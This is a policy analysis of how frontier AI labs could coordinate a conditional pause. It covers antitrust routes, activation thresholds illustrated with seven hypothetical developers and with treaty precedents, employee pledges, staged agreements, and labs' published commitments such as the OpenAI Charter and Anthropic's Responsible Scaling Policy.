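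The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president or an agency acting for him can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. Participants who keep to the approved plan then have a defence against antitrust claims, including those under state law. The agency decides whom to invite and any company can decline, so the activation condition could refer to the agency's list. But agencies have mostly used these agreements to secure supplies and transport, and an agreement to develop less AI would be a novel use. It would also need the support of the president, who in September rejected slowing down.

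Congress could pass an exemption that either names the companies or admits any developer that meets certain conditions. Admitting any qualifying developer would partly answer Gomez's objection. Felstead suggested in an earlier Lawfare article that Congress could create safe harbours or copy the 2015 cybersecurity law's exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. A copy would have to be much broader to cover a pause, because the 2015 law expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, doesn't solve the problem either, since it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research.

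The last route is a direct mandate, in which a statute orders developers to stop at a specified capability level and they don't need to agree with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The statute's definition of a covered developer determines who must pause, and no covered developer can hold out for better terms.

| Route | Who decides which companies take part | Remaining antitrust risk |
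|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The companies that apply | Private plaintiffs, states and the FTC can still sue |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The sponsoring agency, but companies can decline | Low for conduct within the approved plan |
| Exemption by statute | Congress, but companies can decline | Depends on the wording |
| Direct mandate | Congress, and companies cannot decline | Very low for required conduct |

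None of these removes the risk abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it expressly mentions limits on production and technical development. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies assess for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions and have to prove that it does if challenged. A pact of every leading lab would have most trouble with the last condition, which would be easier to meet if strong rivals were free to continue.

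European regulators punish agreements about technology as well as prices. Clubic reports that the Commission fined car makers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust emissions better than the law required. The labs could make the same mistake once a mandate was in force. If Congress required a 60-day wait before a new model could help build its successor, an agreement among the labs never to wait longer would restrict competition on safety.

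### The official response

US officials have offered to talk but have shown little interest in an exemption. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust head, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In February, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, to replace guidelines withdrawn in December 2024. AI Central reported in July that the agencies had not yet issued any new guidance.

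Amodei's September request made Ferguson suspicious. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Ferguson, speaking for himself, said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Two days later, Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of the antitrust division, said the administration was considering an update to its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity cooperation. He would meet any frontier lab with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The 2014 guidance covers technical information about threats, so an update could easily leave a joint pause as legally risky as before.

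The labs disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing AI safety, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Both statements are compatible with Felstead's analysis, because a lab can improve its own safety and discuss risks without promising to stop. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but such a waiver might not cover an agreement to limit development reached in those conversations.

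By 7 October the requests had grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) describes resistance from lawmakers and smaller technology companies, who asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

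In November, Amodei focused on legislation that would apply to every covered developer. The labs may lobby for such a law together, since the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint appeals to government, even for rules that reduce competition. But they could not safely stop work together to pressure Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal.

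## How should the pausing participants be counted?

A statute can order every covered developer to stop on the same day, so nobody has to count who has agreed. If developers are free to decline, the agreement needs a rule for when it takes effect. There are four main options:

- Everyone on a list: the pause starts once every named developer has joined.
- A minimum number: it starts once any five developers have joined, say.
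- A minimum share: each developer has a weight, such as its share of the pool's computing power, and the pause starts once the participants' weights add up to a set total.
- A double test: it starts once the participants reach both a minimum number and a minimum share.

### Seven developers

Suppose seven developers, A to G, hold 28%, 22%, 18%, 12%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the pool's computing power.

If all seven must join, any of them can block the pause, even G with its 4% of the computing power. A threshold of five is much easier to meet, but C, D, E, F and G could meet it without either leader. The pause would then cover only 50% of the computing power, and both leaders could keep racing with the other half.

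A threshold of 70% rules that out. If A refuses, the other six still hold 72% and the pause can start. But if anyone else refuses too, the rest hold at most 68% and it can't. Once A has refused, any of the other six can therefore block the pause, and G has the same power to do so as B. Raising the threshold to 75% would let A block the pause alone.

A threshold based only on share can leave too many developers outside the pause. A, B, C and G hold 72%, so they could start a pause while D, E and F carried on. Requiring both at least five developers and at least 70% prevents this, and also stops the five smallest developers from starting a pause without the leaders. Of the 21 possible groups of five, 12 meet both requirements. The nine that fail are the six without A and the three that include A but lack B and one of C, D or E.

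| Rule | Least computing power that can start a pause | Who can block it | Chance that it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 100% | Any one developer | 21% |
| Five of seven | 50% | Any three | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | Any group with more than 30% | 75% |
| 75% | 76% | A alone, or any group with more than 25% | 64% |
| Five and 70% | 70% | Any three, or any group with more than 30% | 73% |

The last column assumes that each developer independently has an 80% chance of joining. On that assumption, adding the requirement of five developers to the 70% threshold only slightly lowers the chance that the pause starts. But it gives small developers more power to block the pause. If E, F and G all refuse, only four developers remain and the pause can't start, even though those four hold 80% of the computing power.

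Under the double test, A can also race alone, because the other six pass it without A. If the others think a pause is pointless without the leader, they should name A as a required participant and accept that this gives A a veto.

Real companies would argue about their shares of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates give Google DeepMind about 26% of the computing power that the five big American labs use. But the estimate for DeepMind is uncertain enough that its true share could be anywhere from 18% to 35%, even if the other four estimates are exact. At the top of that range, DeepMind alone could prevent a 70% threshold from being met. The parties would need audited figures before they signed.

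Computing power is also an imperfect weight. Moonshot has shown that a developer with little computing power may be only a few months behind the leader, yet that developer's refusal to pause would barely affect the result of a test based on shares of computing power.

### How treaty thresholds have worked

Four well-known treaties used rules like these to decide when they would take effect.

| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted | Took effect | Status in December 2026 |
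|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | Every UN member state is a party |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Never | 35 of the 44 have ratified |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 | In force, but its last targets ended in 2020 |
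| Paris Agreement | 55 countries, and 55% of global emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | In force without the United States |

The test-ban treaty shows how a few states can block an agreement that requires everyone on a list to ratify. It would take effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratified. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, which would be enough under almost any other rule. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office, names the nine listed states that have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

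A shorter list would not have been enough to bring the treaty into force. Seven of those nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it. If the drafters had listed only today's nine nuclear-armed states, the treaty would still lack seven of them. Exempting small AI developers removes many possible vetoes, but it doesn't help if the leading developers are the ones who refuse.

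The drafters also listed a state that had already objected. UNODA records that India opposed the draft in 1996, partly because it considered the rule on entry into force unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. The other states adopted the text anyway, and the list gave India a veto over a treaty it did not want. Naming DeepSeek as a required participant in an AI agreement without asking DeepSeek would repeat this mistake.

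The count can also fall. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, which cut the total from 36 to 35. Between 1999 and 2023, member states held 13 conferences on speeding up ratification, but the list is no shorter. Labs could avoid both problems by making signatures irrevocable for a fixed period and agreeing in advance on how to amend the list.

Even so, the largest nuclear powers haven't resumed regular testing, although the treaty hasn't taken effect. The United States, Russia and China have announced no nuclear explosions since 1996. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests. Labs might likewise hold back while they wait for the last signature. But those countries already had working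 weapons, whereas a lab that holds back loses customers every month.

Kyoto's double test made Russia's ratification essential after President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. The United States had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions and Russia about 17%, so the remaining industrialised countries accounted for about 64% with Russia and only 47% without it. This put Russia in the same position as G after A's refusal. Russia ratified in November 2004, two and a half years after the treaty had reached 55 countries. In the meantime, the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin promised on the same day to speed up ratification.

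Developing countries counted towards the 55 ratifications the Kyoto Protocol needed to take effect, although it set them no emissions targets. Small developers with no duties under an AI pause agreement could make up its required number of participants in the same way, so only developers that would have to pause should count.

Kyoto took effect without the largest emitter, the United States, so it isn't evidence that double tests fail. A 65% threshold would have given the United States a veto. But Kyoto took seven years to take effect, and labs can't wait that long because their shares of computing power may change completely in two. Kyoto's second set of targets shows the danger of delay even more clearly. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. An offer to pause should therefore expire if the others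 haven't signed by a certain date.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for a pause that starts with a few large labs. It needed only 11 ratifications, but the ratifying countries had to account for two-thirds of global consumption of the controlled chemicals. It took effect on the earliest date its text allowed, and most countries joined later. But governments could estimate consumption from production and trade figures, and it is much harder to see how a company uses its chips. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals also made the obligations bearable, while nobody has a substitute for a frontier model.

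The Paris Agreement met its threshold for entering into force in under ten months. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of global emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. But each country sets its own target under the agreement, so countries could join without committing to large cuts. A group of labs could meet a high participation threshold just as quickly if each lab chose how much to slow down.

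The Paris Agreement's threshold also applied only once, when the agreement took effect. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force for everyone else. Labs would be unlikely to accept that arrangement, since a company that paused because another company had paused would want to resume if the other resumed. A pause therefore has to keep meeting its threshold after it starts.

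### The employee pledge

Employees could also pause without their companies. In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge to stop work on improving AI models for at least K months if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs internationally" signed it. The post did not specify K or N. It suggested seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

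A website would verify where each person worked but keep the names secret until the condition was met. It would publish the total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so that people could see when the condition was close to being met and make plans. Anyone could withdraw, and people who left their lab would be expected to do so.

Requiring N employees "from each" lab lets any one workforce block the pause. If N is 100, and 500 people sign at each of six labs but only 99 sign at the seventh, 3,099 people have signed and nobody pauses. If each workforce independently had a 60% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it less than 3% of the time. A requirement of N employees at at least five of the seven labs would be met about 42% of the time, but the labs that fell short could be the leading ones.

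An employer or government could also block the pledge by frightening the staff of one lab. The post acknowledges that Chinese researchers may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs, and that many foreign researchers in America would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor if they lost theirs. The researchers least free to join could therefore stop the pledge for everyone. The post asks whether a version without the Chinese labs would be worthwhile, and whether Western researchers would still take part.

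One reason for asking so much is that other labs could catch up during a pause. A reader of the post estimated that labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI. Requiring only a total of 700 signatures would remove the vetoes, but all 700 signatories might work at the same lab, and then only that lab would slow down.

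The same N would also affect labs differently depending on their size. A hundred people are a tenth of a staff of 1,000 but a hundredth of a staff of 10,000, so their absence would have little effect on the larger lab. A share of each lab's capabilities researchers would be a better measure, though outsiders would find it harder to check.

### What counts as one participant?

The rules for the seven developers count companies. An agreement could instead count training runs, or the amount of computing power that has stopped.

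Training runs are closer to what a pause is meant to prevent, but a lab controls how many it has. It could split one run in two, or plan a run only to cancel it. A lab that had just finished a run could also count as paused without giving anything up.

If participants are counted by computing power, the drafter has to be careful about what "70%" refers to. Suppose A, B, C, F and G join. They hold 78% of the pool's computing power, but if each normally uses a fifth of its chips for pretraining and stops only that, just 15.6% of the pool's computing power has stopped. The labs may also use those chips for experiments the next day. It seems best to count companies, weighted by computing power, and define separately what each must stop.

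Whether Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining counts as a pause depends on that definition. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic would count as paused under an agreement that bans new pretraining runs, but not under one that bans work on more capable models.

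Amodei called six weeks "substantial", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. But Lifland estimated the real delay at two or three days, which is 5% to 7% of six weeks. If he is even roughly right, Anthropic should not count as a full participant in a six-week pause.

A ban on all research would go too far, since a pause is supposed to give people time for safety work. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. But the two kinds of work are difficult to separate. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research and that the company itself decides what qualifies.

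An agreement could avoid much of this argument by limiting the size of experiments. It could, for example, cap each experiment at 1% of the computing power used in the lab's last large run. A lab could still do 100 of these experiments with the computing power of that large run, so the agreement would also have to limit the total. An evaluator with access to the lab's computing records could check both limits without judging what each experiment was for.

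Pachocki's common limits would avoid the question in another way, by letting a developer do any research as long as its models stayed below an agreed level. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea. But perplexity barely reflects improvements in reasoning, so small experiments could still make a model much more capable without breaching a limit based on perplexity alone.

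### Mergers and newcomers

A merger can end a pause even if nobody resumes training. Suppose A, B, C, F and G have met the double test with 78% of the computing power, and then F and G merge. The group still holds 78%, but it now has only four participants. To prevent this, the agreement could keep counting a merged company as two participants until the pause ends. It would also need to keep counting a company that splits as one, because otherwise a developer could supply a missing participant by creating a subsidiary.

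If a participant merges with an outsider, the duty to pause should cover the combined company. Sometimes one company hires another's staff without buying the company itself, as Microsoft did with Inflection. A participant whose staff left this way could still count as paused while its former researchers trained models elsewhere. A participant should therefore no longer count if most of its research staff or computing power goes to an outsider.

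A new developer could make the pause fail the test. If an eighth with as much computing power as D entered the pool, the five participants' share would fall from 78% to just under 70%. An existing outsider could do the same by expanding. If everyone but A had joined, A could end its rivals' pause by buying chips, and it would need only about 11% more computing power to bring the other six below 70%.

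The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols avoided this by using emissions or consumption from a fixed year. Labs could likewise freeze their shares on the day they sign, but a fixed count would not reflect an outsider's real gains. A separate clause could let participants end the pause early if outsiders' computing power or capabilities passed an agreed level. The parties could set that level well above ordinary growth, so that a few extra chips would not trigger the clause.

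### Starting small

The parties can use staged activation, in which a small group starts with light duties that grow as others join. Amodei's three-step plan roughly follows this pattern, starting with each company admitting evaluators and ending with governments. He notes that the White House accord has since recommended steps similar to admitting evaluators across the industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that voluntary standards will work better when permanent evaluators can verify them.

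His plan has no numbers that would move the companies from one step to the next. With the seven developers, a staged agreement might look like this:

| Stage | Takes effect when | What participants must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any three have joined | Admit evaluators and report computing power and planned training runs |
| 2 | Five have joined, with 70% of computing power | Wait 60 days before using a new model to improve its successor |
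| 3 | Six have joined, with 85% | Stop training past an agreed capability level |

Even E, F and G could start the first stage. They hold only 20% of the computing power, but they would lose little by reporting it. The evaluators could then begin producing the audited figures that the second stage needs. Similarly, the test-ban treaty's preparatory commission has been setting up a worldwide verification system since 1996, although the ban itself has never taken effect.

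By the third stage, A, B and C each have a veto, because without C the others hold only 82%. This seems reasonable for a duty as heavy as a full stop. If C later left, the remaining five or six developers could return to the second stage instead of abandoning the agreement, as long as they still had 70%.

The weak point is the move between stages. If four developers have joined and the fifth would trigger the 60-day wait, D and E may each hold out, hoping the other will sign, and the group could stay at the first stage indefinitely. The four might not mind, since they would get credit for taking part while giving up very little.

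The Montreal Protocol's duties grew after it took effect. The treaty originally required parties to freeze their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and then halve it by the late 1990s, but in 1990 they agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000. A large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. Under the original voting rule, that majority had to include two-thirds of the parties voting and account for at least half of total consumption.

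Competing labs would take a serious antitrust risk if they voted on how much to restrict each other. They would do better to write all the stages into the original agreement, get a government to authorise it, and then have each developer commit to every stage at once. Fewer developers might sign at first, but those that did could not stop at the light duties of the early stages once the others had joined.

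## What goes wrong when the condition is only that "enough" others pause?

Each stage in that example starts at a stated number of developers and share of computing power, so the parties can tell when a duty begins. Most offers made in 2026 include no such figures. Under these offers, a lab would in effect stop if enough others did, and would decide for itself what "enough" meant.

The word "enough" can leave four things open: how many others must pause, which ones, how completely, and for how long. Suppose four of the seven developers announce that they have stopped pretraining for a month. If a fifth wanted only four others to pause, it would have to stop too. But if it cared mostly about A, it would check whether A was one of the four. It might also object that all four were still improving their existing models, or that a month was too short to matter. Several labs could sign the same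 sentence in good faith and disagree on all four points.

Public statements seldom use the word "enough", although Astral Codex Ten quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on "enough major powers". More often, they answer one or two of the four questions. The campaigners' demand specifies how many labs must pause and roughly which ones, because it requires every other major lab in the world to join. But the word "credibly" doesn't specify how completely each lab must stop or what would prove it.

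Anthropic's June condition, that others stop in a verifiable manner, is stricter. A chief executive's promise to halt training may be credible, but it doesn't let anyone verify the halt. Anthropic didn't specify how sure the verifier would have to be. The phrase "multiple well-resourced labs" is also imprecise, since it could mean two labs or ten.

Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*. Hahn notes that Anthropic accepted that a credible pause needs a stated trigger, a stated end and an adjudicator, but settled none of them. OpenAI was no more specific in November when it asked every frontier lab to promise never to build superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI named no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

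### A chain of five labs

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person's idea of "enough". He imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will riot once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to a person who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, only the first person riots.

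The same thing can happen with five labs that wait for each other to pause:

| Lab | Others it wants to see paused | Does it pause? | The same, if B wants two | Does it pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |

In the first case A stops, which meets B's condition, then C's, D's and E's. In the second case A stops and everybody else waits, because B reads "enough others" as two labs instead of one. The average number of other labs required rises only from 2 to 2.2, and B may be just as worried about AI as before. An outside observer would probably conclude that the industry wanted a pause in the first case and that only one lab did in the second. Everybody else also waits if B requires only one other lab to stop but can't tell that A has.

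A strict reading of "enough" prevents more pauses the earlier it occurs in the chain. If C wants three partners instead of two, only A and B pause, but if D wants four instead of three, C pauses too. If each of the four labs after A has an independent 10% chance of wanting one more partner than intended, the chance that all five pause is only about 66%.

But all five labs in the second case would be content with a full pause, because each would then have four partners. The pause fails only because no lab is willing to stop second. If the labs signed an agreement to stop on the same day once all had signed, none would have to stop second. Public pledges that rely on labs watching each other can therefore fail even when a joint agreement between the same labs would succeed.

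### How a lab can avoid its duty

So far the labs have been honest about what they want. A vague condition also helps a lab that would rather not pause.

A lab that wants to continue can most easily do so by claiming that the condition is unmet. According to Hahn, Anthropic warned in June that the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead. If the condition is vague, the lab can continue openly by saying that its rivals' pause is too partial or too short, without breaking its word.

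A lab can also try to pause last. If it would be satisfied with one partner, it gains by saying it needs four, because it can keep training until the other four have stopped. If all five labs do this, none of them pauses, even if each would have paused with one partner.

If the agreement doesn't define whose pause counts, a lab can also always find a developer that hasn't stopped and use it as a reason to continue. Anthropic warned in June that slowing down unilaterally could backfire if less cautious developers continued (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats this as an excuse in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. He argues that the company wants people to talk about an option it doesn't plan to take, and that it will probably always point to China. The warning could be correct and still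 serve as an excuse. An agreement could deal with this by stating in advance which outsiders' progress would release members from the pause.

Finally, a lab can leave early because of an allegation that a rival has resumed training. Suppose all five labs have paused under the original requirements, which range from zero partners for A to four for E, and a false report spreads that B is training again. E now counts three partners instead of four, so it leaves. D then counts two and leaves, and C counts one and leaves. A and B are still pausing, but the other three are training because of the false report. Even if B later clears its name, those three may have started expensive training runs that they don't want to abandon.

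### Promises that already depend on rivals

Companies have already published promises that depend on what their competitors do. None is strictly a conditional pause, but each requires the company to judge its rivals.

The oldest is in OpenAI's Charter, where OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

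This is more exact about timing than most of the 2026 pledges. But OpenAI doesn't say who would estimate the chance or decide whether the rival was value-aligned. A company that distrusts its competitors can easily conclude that none of them is value-aligned. The trigger also applies only to a single project. If three rivals each had an independent 30% chance of success within two years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%, but none of them would meet the trigger.

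It isn't clear how much the clause still matters. OpenAI later published a new set of principles, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they don't mention stepping aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a clause that works in the opposite direction. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the 2025 revision, under which OpenAI might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The 2025 text would require OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions matter, but OpenAI itself would judge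 the risk, and one competitor's release would be enough for it to consider relaxing its requirements.

Anthropic has written the most detailed promises of this kind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policy required it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with commitments that depend partly on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, argues that the old promise was never quite as firm as it seemed, because the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't match them.

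Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the new commitments in an appendix. Two of them can require a delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are about to, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay as needed to match or exceed their protections. A third commitment doesn't necessarily involve a delay. It requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a single competitor's better safeguard where this costs no more.

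| Clause | Whose conduct matters | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | One safety-conscious project close to AGI | Stop competing and help |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | One competitor with weak safeguards | Possibly relax its own |
| Anthropic, when in the lead | Every competitor, all of them behind | Delay as needed to contain the risk |
| Anthropic, when rivals are safe | Every competitor with a comparable model | Delay as needed to match them |

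Anthropic's two delay clauses leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and one rival both have highly capable models, and the rival has poor safeguards. The first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because the rival can't make a strong safety argument. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay if one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic lacks evidence about what that competitor is doing. That holds even if the two labs are far ahead of everyone else and could stop together without losing their lead.

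Even the term "highly capable" is open to dispute. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI's overall capabilities reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches adds that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. Well-specified tasks are only part of overall capability, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the threshold has been met, but it is close enough that two honest readers could disagree about whether the clauses apply yet.

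Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. A member of its own staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides how to interpret the policy. About once a year, outsiders review whether the company followed its main procedures, but not the substance of the outcome.

The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) explains that it added wording about this freedom to pause in April, after readers asked for greater clarity. It delayed pretraining in the autumn, which shows that the freedom is real. But rivals can't plan around it, because it doesn't assure them that Anthropic will pause.

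### When nobody knows how much is needed

Experiments suggest that uncertainty about a threshold can stop people from cooperating even when they would all benefit from reaching it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had students play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip earned each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15.

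Some groups knew that 150 chips would prevent the catastrophe. Others knew only that the number needed was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that knew only the range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The payoffs show why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can save €15 by buying 15 chips for €6. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip's ordinary return brings the total to €0.20, but the chip costs €1 once the cheap ones have run out. The group gains €2 from each chip. Each player would therefore prefer that the others buy the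 expensive chips, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp division between the two. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip near the threshold pays for itself only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Modestly reducing a large uncertainty might therefore make no difference to the outcome.

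The odds of each possible threshold may also be unknown, as they usually are with AI. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, had groups of six play a public goods game over ten rounds. Uncertainty about the threshold made groups less successful, especially when players didn't know how likely each threshold was. Groups did better if their members contributed early and shared the burden fairly.

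These results apply only loosely to a pause. The threshold in the experiments is a danger point, the amount of effort that prevents a disaster. The AI equivalent is how many labs must stop, or at what capability they must stop, to avoid a catastrophe, and better drafting can't settle that. Uncertainty about participation concerns how many labs will join and how many partners each of them wants, and the labs could remove much of it by writing down a number.

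Both kinds can discourage a lab in the same way, though. Suppose a successful pause is worth 20 to each of five labs, and each participant loses 10 by pausing. If three labs have joined and everyone knows that four are needed, a fourth lab gains 20 and loses 10 by joining, so it joins. But if the number needed is equally likely to be two, three, four or five, joining raises the chance of success by only 25 percentage points. That is worth 5, less than the 10 the lab would lose, so it stays out.

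A stated participation threshold therefore settles how many labs must join, but not whether a pause by that many would prevent the danger. Four labs might reach their threshold and pause while the fifth builds the dangerous system anyway. A clear but slightly arbitrary number may still work better than a range that reflects the real uncertainty, because each lab can see what its own signature achieves. The experiments are only suggestive evidence for this, since the threshold was set at random and the students could not negotiate a clearer one.

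### Should one lab simply go first?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company would not always agree more readily to "we'll stop if they do" than to "we'll stop", contrary to what many people assume. He was replying to Scott Alexander, who had criticised the demand that labs stop whatever their rivals do. Irving thinks conditional pauses ask too much of companies, because a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies don't tend to do.

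Anthropic's own policy partly supports him. Its commitments require "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about competitors, and the company expects that it will often lack enough information. A board can readily approve a halt to its own training run, but persuading it to stop a multibillion-dollar project because someone has inferred that four secretive competitors have probably stopped theirs is much harder.

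Irving's alternative is a limited unilateral pause. A leading lab announces that it has stopped capability research, either only its frontier training runs or its small-scale work too, and moves the staff to alignment and products. Because the lab defines the pause itself, it can fit the definition to its existing teams and avoid much of the disruption that a jointly negotiated definition would cause. It then works with other companies and countries to improve the definition and make it more compatible with their work. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

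In the chain of five labs, a lab that announces a limited pause on its own is the one that goes first. This works if another lab needs only one partner and can see that the first has stopped. If every other lab wants at least two partners, the first lab pauses for a while and then resumes work. Two labs that announced limited pauses together would have a better chance of getting others to join.

Anthropic's objection to a lone pause also applies to Irving's plan. In its policy, the company argues that if responsible developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This objection is stronger against an indefinite pause than against a three-month one. But even a short pause can shrink a developer's lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant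 chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. That was a delay in release, and a delay in training might shrink the lead more.

Investors may be more patient than executives fear. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its pretraining delay made headlines. The rise is weak evidence that shareholders approved, because an index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

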